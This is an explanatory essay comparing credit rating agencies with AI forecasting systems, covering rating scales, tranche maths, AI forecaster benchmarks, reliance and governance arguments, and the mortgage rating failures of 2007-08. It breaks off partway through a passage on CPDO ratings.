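# What credit rating agencies teach about governing AI forecasters

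## What credit ratings and AI forecasts are

A credit rating is a letter grade that expresses an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower or a security is to repay in full and on time. Companies and governments usually obtain one before borrowing from investors. Credit rating agencies have been in business since 1909, when John Moody began grading American railroad bonds. An AI forecaster is an AI system that researches a question about the future and answers with a probability. Start-ups, hedge funds and AI laboratories now build such systems, and some sell the forecasts to investors, companies and governments. Rating agencies and sellers of AI forecasts both sell judgments about future events to customers who cannot easily check them at the time. The agencies have a century of results, including the collapse of their mortgage ratings in 2007 and 2008, while AI forecasters have had about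 two years of serious testing.

### How an agency arrives at a grade

Three firms, S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch, account for roughly 95% of the ratings outstanding in the United States. S&P and Fitch use the same letters, from AAA at the top down to D for a borrower already in default. Moody's uses Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on. The agencies divide most letter grades further with a plus or minus (at Moody's, a number from 1 to 3). Each step on the scale, such as from AA to AA-, is called a notch. Grades of BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) and better count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or junk. Many laws and investment contracts refer to this cutoff.

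The agencies do not promise a default rate for any letter. What a grade implies has to come from the record afterwards. S&P has tracked the companies it rates since 1981, and the rounded averages look like this:

| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Companies in default within ten years (S&P) |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, AA | Aaa, Aa | under 1% |
| A | A | a little over 1% |
| BBB | Baa | about 3% |
| BB | Ba | about 11% |
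| B | B | just under 25% |
| CCC and lower | Caa and lower | about half |

The steps between ratings are uneven. The ten-year default risk hardly changes from AAA to A but grows about eightfold from BBB to B. Moody's also considers how much investors would recover after a default, so its Baa and S&P's BBB are similar but not identical measures.

People decide the grade. The borrower asks for a rating and, since the 1970s, has usually paid for it. A lead analyst goes through the accounts, meets the managers, compares the company with others in its industry and recommends a grade. A rating committee of several analysts then questions the recommendation and votes. The agency tells the borrower the result shortly before publishing it, and the borrower may point out errors or appeal with new facts. After publication, the agency keeps monitoring the borrower, and the committee votes on any change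 to the grade.

### Slicing a pool of loans

Structured finance works differently because the seller can design the security to get the grade it wants. The seller pools loans and divides the payments into slices that bear losses in a fixed order. When the loans are home loans, the result is a mortgage-backed security.

Suppose a bank puts ten mortgages of $100,000 each into a trust. Each has a 5% chance of default, a risk that falls between BBB and BB on the record in the table. To keep the example simple, a default wipes out the whole loan, though in practice the lender recovers part of the money by selling the house. The trust sells three slices. The junior slice, worth $100,000, bears the first loss. The mezzanine slice, worth $200,000, bears the second and third. The senior slice, worth the remaining $700,000, loses money only if four or more borrowers default.

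If the borrowers default independently of one another, the chance of exactly *k* defaults is the binomial formula C(10, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(10−*k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* loans out of ten. Adding up the terms gives these risks:

| Slice | Loses money if | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Junior, $100,000 | at least 1 loan defaults | 40% |
| Mezzanine, $200,000 | at least 2 loans default | 8.6% |
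| Senior, $700,000 | at least 4 loans default | 0.1% |

So 70% of the money is now in a security with about a one-in-a-thousand chance of any loss. That is well within the AAA range, although no loan in the pool came near that grade.

The mezzanine slice is harder to sell, and the collateralized debt obligation (CDO) solved that problem by repeating the slicing. An arranger buys the mezzanine slices of ten such pools, puts them into a new trust and slices again. Suppose the new senior slice is 60% of the total and takes a loss only if five or more of the ten mezzanine slices fail. If each has an 8.6% chance of failing, and failures are again independent, that happens less than once in a thousand times. Across the ten original pools, $7 million out of $10 million was already AAA. The CDO adds $1.2 million, bringing the AAA share to 82%.

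Real deals had thousands of loans and a dozen or more slices, and arrangers usually split the senior part into several AAA classes that were repaid at different times. In American subprime mortgage deals of the mid-2000s, roughly 80% of the value was rated AAA. The AAA share was about the same in CDOs built mostly from lower-rated mortgage slices.

This result depends on the borrowers defaulting independently. If all ten always defaulted together, the senior slice would have the same 5% risk as a single loan, nearly fifty times the earlier figure. An agency that rates such a security therefore forecasts both how often borrowers default and how much they default together, and the second affects the senior slice far more.

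### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is built on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The builder adds a program, often called a scaffold, that takes the model through a series of research steps, gives it search tools and combines its answers.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI forecaster at work. Alexander asked a system built by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (separate instances of the model, each with part of the research) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it returned 7%, with an explanation and 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system from the firm Preseen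 gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster (a person with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts) said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the wording. The three forecasts are strikingly close, but their agreement is not evidence that any of them is right.

The steps vary by system, but the leading systems have much in common. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes Cassi AI's system, which first breaks the question into sub-questions and search queries. It then retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models forecast from the filtered material, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final number.

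*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), published by the hedge fund Bridgewater, gives more detail. It describes a system that starts several agents on the same question. Each agent searches the news on its own, using the results of each query to write the next, and then gives a probability. Single runs were unstable because an agent might miss a key article or settle on the wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past). Averaging many runs corrected much of this. When the researchers instead had a model read all the forecasts and produce a final one, the result was less accurate than the simple average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Adding a supervisor agent that looks for points on which the runs disagree, and runs extra searches to settle them, did help.

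Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so they may forecast a 60% chance for an event whose true chance is 85%. The last step in the Bridgewater system is an arithmetic correction that moves its forecasts back towards 0 or 100% along a fitted curve, a method called Platt scaling.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs dozens of much simpler bots that all use the same short prompt. The prompt contains a summary of the news, a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, and instructions to state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". In spring 2026 the best of these bots placed in the top 20 of a field of 173, behind more elaborate systems.

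### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration and the Brier score are enough to judge probability forecasts. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

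Suppose ten companies have loans due this year and one defaults. Forecaster A gave every company a 10% chance of default. A is perfectly calibrated, since one in ten did default, and has a Brier score of (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09. Forecaster B gave 5% to each of the nine that survived and 55% to the one that failed, and scores (9 × 0.05² + 0.45²) / 10 = 0.0225. Both expected one default in total, but B's score is better (lower) because B also distinguished the company that failed from the others, which calibration alone does not measure. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

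The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance and states *p*, the expected score is 0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 0.1. Rounding down to zero to look confident worsens the expected score from 0.09 to 0.10.

A Brier score means little unless you know how hard the questions were, because anyone can score well on easy ones. Comparing forecasters therefore requires giving them the same questions or correcting for difficulty. On 498 questions from July 2024, Alur and colleagues report scores of 0.1076 for their system, 0.1110 for the median superforecaster and 0.1451 for the median member of the public. The system ran after the events in question, so the team had to keep later news out of its searches. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results still leaked some. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction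 markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106.

### How good AI forecasters are now

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids the leakage problem by using questions about events that are still open. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if both sides were equally accurate, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they call a gap real. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system, the leader, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's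 system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median.

The institute acknowledged a major limitation, which is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since relied on statistical extrapolation. This limitation drew the main criticism. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published later the same month, argued that the comparison sets constantly improving models against old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and barely updated their predictions, although discussion and updating are central to how superforecasters work. Good Judgment also found many of the questions too easy to answer from sports or climate records, and it suspected the models of copying market prices, because one model's answers in an earlier test had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has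 a stake in the answer, but its criticism of the human baseline is correct.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, examined the suspicion of copying. It found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models were close to useless on market questions without the price in the prompt, and even with it they did worse than if they had repeated the price. This supports Good Judgment about most of the field. It weakens the claim about the leaders less, because the two entries that came closest to beating the price were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price. The evidence on the superforecasters is also thin, since it comes from 39 people who forecast once, on 21 July 2024, with 57 market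 questions resolved so far.

A new superforecaster round would settle much of this. The institute scheduled one for autumn 2026, and no results had appeared by early December.

Metaculus's FutureEval contest provides better evidence because its human forecasts are current. It gives the same live questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and to bots, and hides the professionals' answers so that the bots can't copy them. The organisers pick the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then combine each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. They compare the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means that one team's probability for the actual outcome was about 1.22 times as high as the other's.

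Metaculus's professional forecasters led the AI forecasters by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026, Metaculus reported that the lead was 1.25 points over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the summer lead at 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's professionals as still well ahead of the machines, but these results make that argument out of date.

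Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine of ten in the spring. Averaging also has limits, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains that the gain from averaging depends on forecasters making different errors, so a weaker forecaster with unusual mistakes can add more than a strong one that makes the same errors as the others.

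The best AI forecasters are about level with skilled humans on clearly worded questions that resolve within a few months. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who argued in 2025 that language models could not compete, now calls them close to top human performance in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), where he discloses that he works with Preseen. AI performance on other kinds of question is less certain. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that a test about a year earlier found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first. The experts Alexander spoke to believed that the systems still trailed top superforecasters on these questions. A lender deciding whether to refinance a company is asking a conditional question, often over five or ten years, and the public contests have tested very little of that kind.

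### A grade and a number

Credit ratings are ordinal. AA is safer than A, but the scale doesn't specify by how much. An observer can check whether lower grades default more often than higher ones, but will struggle to show that the grades as a whole were too generous, because the agency never stated a probability of default. AI forecasters give probabilities. A single forecast of 3% is as hard to refute as a single BBB rating, but a few hundred forecasts, recorded with their outcomes, can be used to check calibration and calculate a Brier score.

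The other difference is speed. Agencies want a grade that holds through the ordinary ups and downs of business. They usually review it about once a year and often announce a negative outlook well before they downgrade. An AI forecaster can run again every hour for a few dollars, and de Neufville reckons he would need a week to do the research it does in half an hour. But some of the changes between frequent updates are noise, since two runs on the same question can give different answers when nothing in the world has changed. A client who sees a borrower's default risk go from 3% to 4% overnight cannot tell from the number alone whether the risk has changed or the forecast has just varied between runs.

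## The argument from rating agencies to AI forecasters

Whether that client acts on the 4% depends partly on how good the forecaster is and partly on how the client's lenders, trustees and competitors interpret the number. Credit ratings moved a great deal of money because people in the market expected everyone else to act on them. The case for using the lessons of the rating agencies to govern AI forecasters assumes that AI forecasts will gain influence in a similar way.

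### Accuracy, belief and authority

A forecaster is accurate if outcomes bear out its probabilities. People believe a forecast if it changes their own estimate of what will happen. A forecast has authority if people act on it because they expect others to rely on it, whether or not they believe it themselves.

AI forecasters can be more accurate than people believe. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the site's summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a bot won, the first AI to do so in the seasonal contest. One surprise does not make 15% a bad forecast, but even people who follow these systems closely thought a bot was unlikely to win.

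A source can also keep its authority after people stop believing it, as credit ratings show. The agencies cut Enron to junk on 28 November 2001, four days before the company filed for bankruptcy. Investors were already trading its bonds at prices typical of junk, so few can still have believed the old rating. The downgrade did damage anyway, because it entitled lenders and trading partners to demand money that Enron did not have.

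The opposite happened in August 2011, when S&P lowered the United States from AAA to AA+. Shares fell sharply on the next trading day, but the price of the downgraded Treasury bonds rose. Although S&P's opinion was as public as ever, it had little authority for Treasuries, because investors had their own view of them and most contracts and rules referred to them by name rather than by grade.

Ratings gained authority for practical reasons. They gave investors a shared standard, so a fund in Oslo and a bank in Texas could agree on "AA or better" without reading the same accounts. Investors could look them up for free because borrowers paid for them. Ratings also protected people from blame, since a pension trustee who lost money on AAA bonds could show that he had done what other trustees did. Keynes described the appeal of this in 1931, when he remarked that a sound banker is one who is ruined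 in the conventional way, along with his fellows.

The law also helped give ratings their authority, and some people think it was the main reason for it. In an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper DT Next, the founder of a consulting firm argues that much of the demand for ratings exists because regulators and investment mandates require them, and asks whether anyone would pay for ratings without those requirements. The American law professor Frank Partnoy has made a stronger version of this case since the late 1990s, arguing that the agencies mainly sell access to the benefits that regulation attaches to a good grade. But investors bought John Moody's manuals for two decades before American bank regulators began to use ratings in the 1930s. Ratings first gained authority because they were convenient, and the law later made that authority much harder to lose. AI forecasts may therefore not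 need a legal mandate to become influential in the same way.

### The argument in four premises

The argument from ratings to AI forecasts runs as follows:

1. People and institutions will rely on AI forecasts at scale.
2. They will do so for reasons like those that gave ratings their authority.
3. The harm that ratings did came from identifiable features of that reliance and of the firms that sold the ratings.
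4. Rules aimed at those features therefore carry over to AI forecasts.

If people mostly ignore AI forecasts, there is little to govern. If they use the forecasts heavily but check each one against their own judgement, the result will be ordinary mistakes that ordinary contract law can probably deal with. The history of credit ratings becomes relevant when people stop checking forecasts because relying on them is normal.

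*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators, which governments would supervise. It treats the rating agencies' part in the 2008 crisis as an example of the limits of mixing public and private regulation. That comparison likens the agencies to the firms that would check AI systems, while the argument above likens them to the suppliers of the forecasts, so evidence for one comparison does not automatically support the other.

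### Who relies on AI forecasts now

Hedge funds offer the best-documented cases. Bridgewater, which built the AIA Forecaster described earlier, states in *AIA Labs* that its AI systems "now manage billions of dollars". In *Risks Associated with Use of AI Tools*, it discloses that AI generates the investment logic for one of its products, the AIA Labs Macro Strategy, and warns clients that the outputs will inevitably contain errors, possibly material ones. These are first-hand accounts, but neither gives the share of investment decisions that depends on event probabilities, and Bridgewater built the forecaster for itself. It relies on the forecaster roughly as it relies on its analysts. It gains nothing if other funds use the same forecasts, and would probably lose.

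Other funds use AI for work that is close to forecasting. Antoine Forterre of Man Group told a derivatives conference in June that the firm's AI agents search 40 years of data for predictors of investment performance (FIA, 2026). According to Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*, one such system has produced several dozen signals that the firm approved for live trading, under human oversight. These signals are trading rules found in historical data, not probabilities of events.

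The boutique fund Goose Hollow came closer to acting on a prediction. *Hedge fund's bots hunt for 'non-linear' trade signals* reports that in December 2022 the fund's language models picked out news that a Russian-flagged ship had docked in South Africa. People drew the conclusion from that news, and the firm sold all its South African assets. Five months later the American ambassador accused South Africa of loading arms onto the ship.

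AI-driven funds held only about 1.2% to 1.4% of American hedge fund assets from 2022 to 2024, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). The data end before AI forecasters matched skilled humans, so the share may well be higher now.

Central banks publish more about their methods. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning model that the European Central Bank has used to prepare for interest-rate decisions since the end of 2022. The model takes in about 60 economic variables and produces a range of likely inflation rates. If the bank's official projection sits near the bottom of that range, the staff treat it as a warning that inflation may turn out higher. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the range lay mostly or entirely above the projection, and inflation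 came in 0.2 percentage points above the projection. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two warnings in one year and were reported by the team that runs the model. *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a Czech National Bank model predicts quarterly economic growth with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, against 0.21 for the bank's own economists.

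Both models are statistical tools that central bankers use alongside other tools, not AI forecasters that read the news and answer questions. Central banks generally seem to combine tools in this way. The trade journal Central Banking, in *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*, found in its 2026 survey that most central banks still use traditional models for macroeconomic analysis, and that most economics departments now add machine learning or other AI.

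Two other reports seem to conflict on how much central banks use AI, probably because they cover different staff. SEACEN's *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), a study of central banks in Asia and the Pacific, reports that they are building AI into their policy processes, and gives the use of machine learning to improve economic forecasts as a classic example. In OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025), 61% of central banks say that AI does not yet support their operations in any meaningful way. But OMFIF, a think tank, surveys the people who invest central banks' reserves, while economists do the forecasting. OMFIF also found that banks keep AI away from decisions with financial, reputational or political consequences. NDTV's *World's central banks are wary of AI, struggling to quit the dollar* quotes one participant as saying that "AI helps us see more,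 but decisions must remain with people."

That division of labour is hard to maintain. *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (Mustacchi, 2026) examines monetary-policy decisions in which AI has shaped the information behind them. A committee can vote on every interest-rate change and still depend on a model if the model's output determines which risks the committee hears about.

There is little public evidence that ministries, insurers or ordinary companies have based decisions on an AI forecaster's probabilities, although insurers have priced storms and accidents with statistical models for decades. There is some interest in using AI forecasters, however. Anthony Vassalo, who co-directs forecasting at RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the American government, said in 2025 that he needed an AI only as good as the crowd, not as good as a superforecaster, because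 he wanted it to watch hundreds of questions and pick out those that deserved a human forecaster's time.

Sellers make larger claims. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another that his was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but trading profits are evidence that a system is accurate or fast, not that customers depend on it. A firm that can multiply its own money that quickly also needs customers less. In July 2026 FutureSearch's system was the only specialised AI forecaster that Alexander knew to be open to the public, while Preseen's was in closed beta.

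Aaru, a start-up that sells AI predictions as an alternative to survey research, takes the opposite approach. Its co-founder Ned Koh tells clients "Do not trust us. Do not trust our model" and invites them to question the results (Roytburg, 2026, *21-year-old AI startup cofounder's sales pitch to clients*). Clients who do so are relying on evidence, but a few years of good results could persuade them to stop checking, and the invitation would then only help Aaru sell its predictions.

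So the first premise is still a prediction. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) expect AI forecasts to spread through society, but theirs is a position paper that calls for research and does not measure use. The best reason to expect wide reliance is that AI forecasts are cheaper and faster. Human superforecasters may charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer a question that a machine answers in minutes. Alexander also expects the big AI companies to copy what the start-ups have built, since little prevents it. People would then get forecasts from chatbots they already use, without deciding to buy them separately.

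### Would people rely on them for the same reasons?

Alexander gives three reasons why people may trust an AI forecast more readily than a human one. First, a machine seems neutral, and its precise figures are easier to believe. A person who gives a candidate an 11% chance sounds as if he made the figure up, while the same figure from a computer sounds like a calculation. Second, an AI is a standard product with a name. A manager who cites human superforecasters has to explain who they are, but if "the Preseen AI" had the reputation of the election forecaster Nate Silver, everyone could hire it and cite it. Third, an AI forecaster is not trying to take the user's money, while traders who bet against the user on a prediction market are, and they also exploit gaps between a question's wording and its evident meaning.

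People would believe the forecasts because neutrality is appealing and no opponent argues against them. The brand matters more for authority, because someone who relied on a forecaster that a board or court already knows could defend the decision, as the pension trustee could by citing an AAA rating.

Politicians already ignore experts on many questions, and he doubts that one more expert would change that. Every day he sees well-informed people repeat claims that a chatbot would quickly correct. He has also disregarded AI forecasts himself. He asked two AI forecasters how likely America and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. His own movement is spending heavily on this goal. The forecasters answered 1% and 2.2%. He decided that such systems were not reliable on this question, and carried on.

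These are good reasons to think people will often disbelieve AI forecasts, but weaker reasons to think the forecasts won't acquire authority. Alexander could ignore the number because he didn't have to justify doing so to anyone, whereas a trustee or loan officer who overrides a well-known forecaster and turns out to be wrong has to explain the decision.

de Neufville raises a more practical difficulty. Decision makers seldom know what to do with a single probability, because they also need to know why the event is likely and what would change its chances. Ratings had no such problem, since users had already settled what followed from each grade: investment grade could go into the portfolio and junk could not. A probability becomes just as easy to use once somebody attaches a limit to it, for instance a bank that refuses loans with a default risk above 5%. It then also invites the same unthinking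 use.

AI forecasts most clearly lack a shared reference point. Different systems can give different probabilities for the same question, and no provider's number is the one everybody quotes. Alexander expects prediction markets to fill this gap, because people whose AI forecasters disagree can all point to one price. If he is right, the authority will belong to a price that AI systems largely set by trading against one another, and regulators may find that the nearest equivalent to Moody's is an exchange. On present evidence, the second premise is about two-thirds right, because AI forecasts are cheap and may soon offer a defence, but do not yet give a market its common language.

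### Four differences between ratings and AI forecasts

The most obvious objection is that most AI forecasts have no issuer, meaning a party that pays for a forecast about itself and wants a flattering one. This removes the best-known conflict of interest in the ratings business, but other harms do not depend on it. In the euro area crisis, governments had neither requested nor paid for many of the important sovereign ratings, including S&P's rating of Italy, yet downgrades still added to the pressure on those countries. An issuer can also appear later. A company raising money could ask five AI forecasters about its prospects and put the most favorable answer in its brochure. At a few dollars a question, this would be much cheaper than rating shopping was.

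A stronger objection is that many AI forecasts can be scored within weeks, whereas an agency could be wrong for years before anyone could prove it. Suppose a provider gives 500 different loans a 1% chance of default within three months, and the true chance is 3%. About 15 will default instead of the five the provider predicted. If defaults are independent, a forecaster whose 1% estimate was correct would see 15 or more less than once in 4,000 times, so customers could expose the error within three months. With only 100 loans, the provider would expect one default and see about three. An accurate forecaster would see three or more 8% of the time, so that result would prove little.

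The objection holds for short questions, but the record on a ten-year loan made today won't be complete until 2036. A provider could earn its reputation on questions that resolve quickly and then use it to sell answers to those that don't. The agencies did much the same when they used the reputation they had earned from decades of respectable results on companies to rate CDOs, which had hardly any history.

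Users can also run a rival forecaster for a few dollars, which no buyer of a mortgage security could do with a rating committee. This check is useful when the rival uses different information. Alur and colleagues found that combining prediction-market prices with their system's forecasts made the prices more accurate, even though the system alone was less accurate than the market. Two AI forecasters built on the same few frontier models are less independent than their separate names suggest, so comparing them is a weaker check. Users also may not bother to check. Buyers of mortgage securities could consult a second agency, examine the loan data or ask why an AAA security paid more than other AAA bonds. Many did none of this, because authority makes checking feel unnecessary.

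Finally, AI forecasts may be private and tailored. An agency publishes one grade, while an AI forecaster can give each client a separate answer to a slightly different question. This seriously weakens the second premise, since an answer that no one else sees cannot be a shared reference point, and a trustee can hardly defend himself by citing it as the common standard. Private forecasts can still be dangerous, because a thousand lenders who put much the same question to one system will get much the same answer and may act on it together without knowing that the others have done so. Private answers also leave no public record, so only the provider can tell how often the system was wrong, which removes part of the advantage of quick scoring.

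### What would defeat the argument

The third premise, that the harm came from how people relied on ratings and how agencies sold them, is a historical claim that evidence could overturn. If investor-paid ratings had been as inflated as issuer-paid ones, the fee arrangement would not explain the inflation. If buyers who were not bound to ratings by any rule or contract had bought the same securities and lost as much, mechanical reliance would not explain the losses.

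During the financial crisis, the rating agencies had the same payment model and legal privileges when they rated ordinary companies as when they rated mortgage securities, but their company ratings remained fairly reliable. About 0.4% of the companies that S&P rated investment grade defaulted in 2008. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated Aaa in 2006. The payment model and legal privileges therefore cannot have been sufficient to cause the failure of the mortgage ratings. A defender of the premise needs a narrower cause, such as the agencies' reliance on a handful of banks for most of their mortgage business, or the securities those banks designed to fit the grade, but AI forecasters are less likely to share a narrower cause.

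The banks' own losses are even harder to explain away. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS assembled CDOs and had access to data on the underlying loans, so they did not need an agency to assess the securities for them. Yet they kept large amounts of the senior slices and lost tens of billions of dollars on them. Ratings still played a part, because capital rules that treated AAA securities as nearly riskless gave the banks a reason to hold the slices. But if the sellers were as mistaken as the buyers, much of the damage came from almost everyone underestimating how many American mortgages could default at the same time.

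## Errors shared by many forecasts at once

That underestimate entered the ratings through a few assumptions that each affected thousands of securities. An agency that misjudges one company gets one rating wrong, but an agency that misjudges house prices gets most of its mortgage ratings wrong at once and in the same direction.

### How the mortgage ratings failed

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated 72,461 slices of mortgage-backed securities worth $4.7 trillion and 5,650 slices of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) worth $736 billion. By value, it gave its top grade, Aaa, to 90% of the mortgage-backed securities and 84% of the CDOs. These figures come from *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Moody's benchmark for Aaa was an expected loss of less than 0.0016% over five years, or less than $16 on a $1 million bond.

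In 2003 Moody's began rating some mortgage pools with a model that ran each pool through 1,250 simulated economic futures. House prices in those futures rose by about 4% a year on average. Moody's phased in a similar model for subprime loans in late 2006, when actual house prices had already begun to fall. By early 2009 they were 31% below their peak.

Moody's built its subprime model on thin data. Roger Stein, who led the group that built it, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff that the historical data produced losses Moody's analysts considered too low, so his team adjusted the model until its losses matched the analysts' views (*Key Excerpts from FCIC Staff Interview of Roger Stein*). To set the cushion for an Aaa slice, the model took the loss in the worst of its 1,250 simulated scenarios and multiplied it by more than two. The team also chose that multiplier to fit the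 analysts' expectations, because the historical data gave no guidance on extreme losses. These adjustments made the ratings stricter than the data alone would have, but a buyer who saw a simulation with 1,250 scenarios could easily have mistaken an opinion about the worst case for a measurement.

The crucial assumption in rating CDOs was how likely mortgage securities were to fail together. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the commission's final report, describes how Moody's estimated this from a period of rising house prices and very few missed payments. Moody's then raised the estimate for securities from the same region or with the same servicer (the company that collects the payments), but made other technical choices that lowered it. It concluded that two mortgage securities were less closely linked than two securities backed by credit card or car loans. In late 2008, Moody's replaced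 its correlation estimates with ones two to three times as high.

The agencies also based their CDO ratings on the grades they had already given to the mortgage slices inside, so any error in those grades carried over into the CDO ratings. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011), which draws on 87 interviews, reports that separate groups within the agencies evaluated the two kinds of security. Gary Witt, a manager at Moody's, proposed checking a few CDOs against the mortgage securities they held. His superiors approved the idea, but a contract dispute kept him from buying the software he needed.

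The downgrades began on 10 July 2007. S&P put 612 subprime securities on watch that morning, and Moody's downgraded 399 in the afternoon, worth only about $5.3 billion. All but one of those 399 had originally been rated Baa or lower, but the cuts soon spread to higher grades. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted more than 2,000 downgrades of structured securities in November 2007 alone, and 500 slices that fell by more than ten notches. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch over 6,300 mortgage-backed securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a US Senate subcommittee report.

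The damage to the securities that Moody's had rated Aaa in 2006 was as follows:

| Rated Aaa in 2006 | Later downgraded | Had missed principal payments by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage-backed securities | about 80% | just under 10% |
| CDOs of such securities | over 90% | about 80% |

Most of the downgraded mortgage-backed securities had not missed a principal payment when the commission's staff compiled these figures, so counting downgrades overstates the losses. But a 10% failure rate was still very high for Aaa securities, and the CDOs did far worse.

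### What correlation does to a safe slice

The pool of ten mortgages described earlier shows why. Each loan had a 5% chance of default, and the senior slice lost money only if at least four defaulted.

Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a housing slump while the loans are outstanding. Each loan has a 4% chance of default without a slump and a 14% chance with one. The average is still 5% (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14%), so anyone who looks at one loan at a time sees no difference. A more severe version, with 2% without a slump and 32% with one, also averages 5%. The table gives the risk to the pool's senior slice, and to the senior slice of a CDO made from ten such pools, assuming that any slump hits all ten.

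| Defaults | Senior slice of the pool | Senior slice of the CDO |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Mild slump | 0.4% | 4% |
| Severe slump | 4% | 10% |

When a severe slump is possible, the CDO's senior slice is twice as risky as any single mortgage in the pools, because almost all the mezzanine slices fail together in the slump and diversification gives little protection. The pool's junior slice becomes safer. Its chance of loss falls from 40% to 26%, because when defaults cluster in bad times, more pools have no defaults in good times. Correlation therefore moves risk from the junior slice, which everybody knew was dangerous, to the senior slice, which investors bought for safety.

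In the mild case, the correlation between any two loans' defaults is only about 0.02. That would be very hard to detect in data from years without a slump, and most of the agencies' data came from such years.

### Bad luck, bad models and hidden mistakes

If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been right. Stein told the commission's staff that a single outcome cannot settle whether a probability was correct. A bad model, by contrast, gives the wrong probability for what the forecaster could have known at the time. In the worst case, the forecaster knows about a mistake and leaves the forecast in place. Customers see a failed forecast in all three cases, so they need evidence of how the forecaster produced it and what the forecaster did afterwards.

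Moody's older mortgage ratings came from a poor model fitted to thin data. Moody's could call them partly unlucky, since Americans had not seen a national fall in house prices on this scale since the Great Depression. Its ratings from late 2007 are much harder to excuse. In October 2006 a sister company, Moody's Economy.com, had reported that national house prices would probably fall in 2007 and that nearly 20 metropolitan areas would suffer a crash. By late February 2007, an index tracking the cost of insuring BBB-rated subprime securities had lost more than 30% of its value. Moody's made its large cuts to Baa mortgage securities about eight months later. Even after the July downgrades, it rated another $119 billion of mortgage-backed securities, 90% of them Aaa. Pressure from the issuers who paid for the ratings is probably part of the explanation.

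Moody's rating of constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs) is a clear case of a hidden mistake. European banks began selling these notes in 2006. The notes earned their return by selling insurance against defaults on large groups of companies, and they offered about two percentage points more than the interbank lending rate. Moody's had no model for them, so it wrote one, and it gave the first notes an Aaa rating in September 2006.

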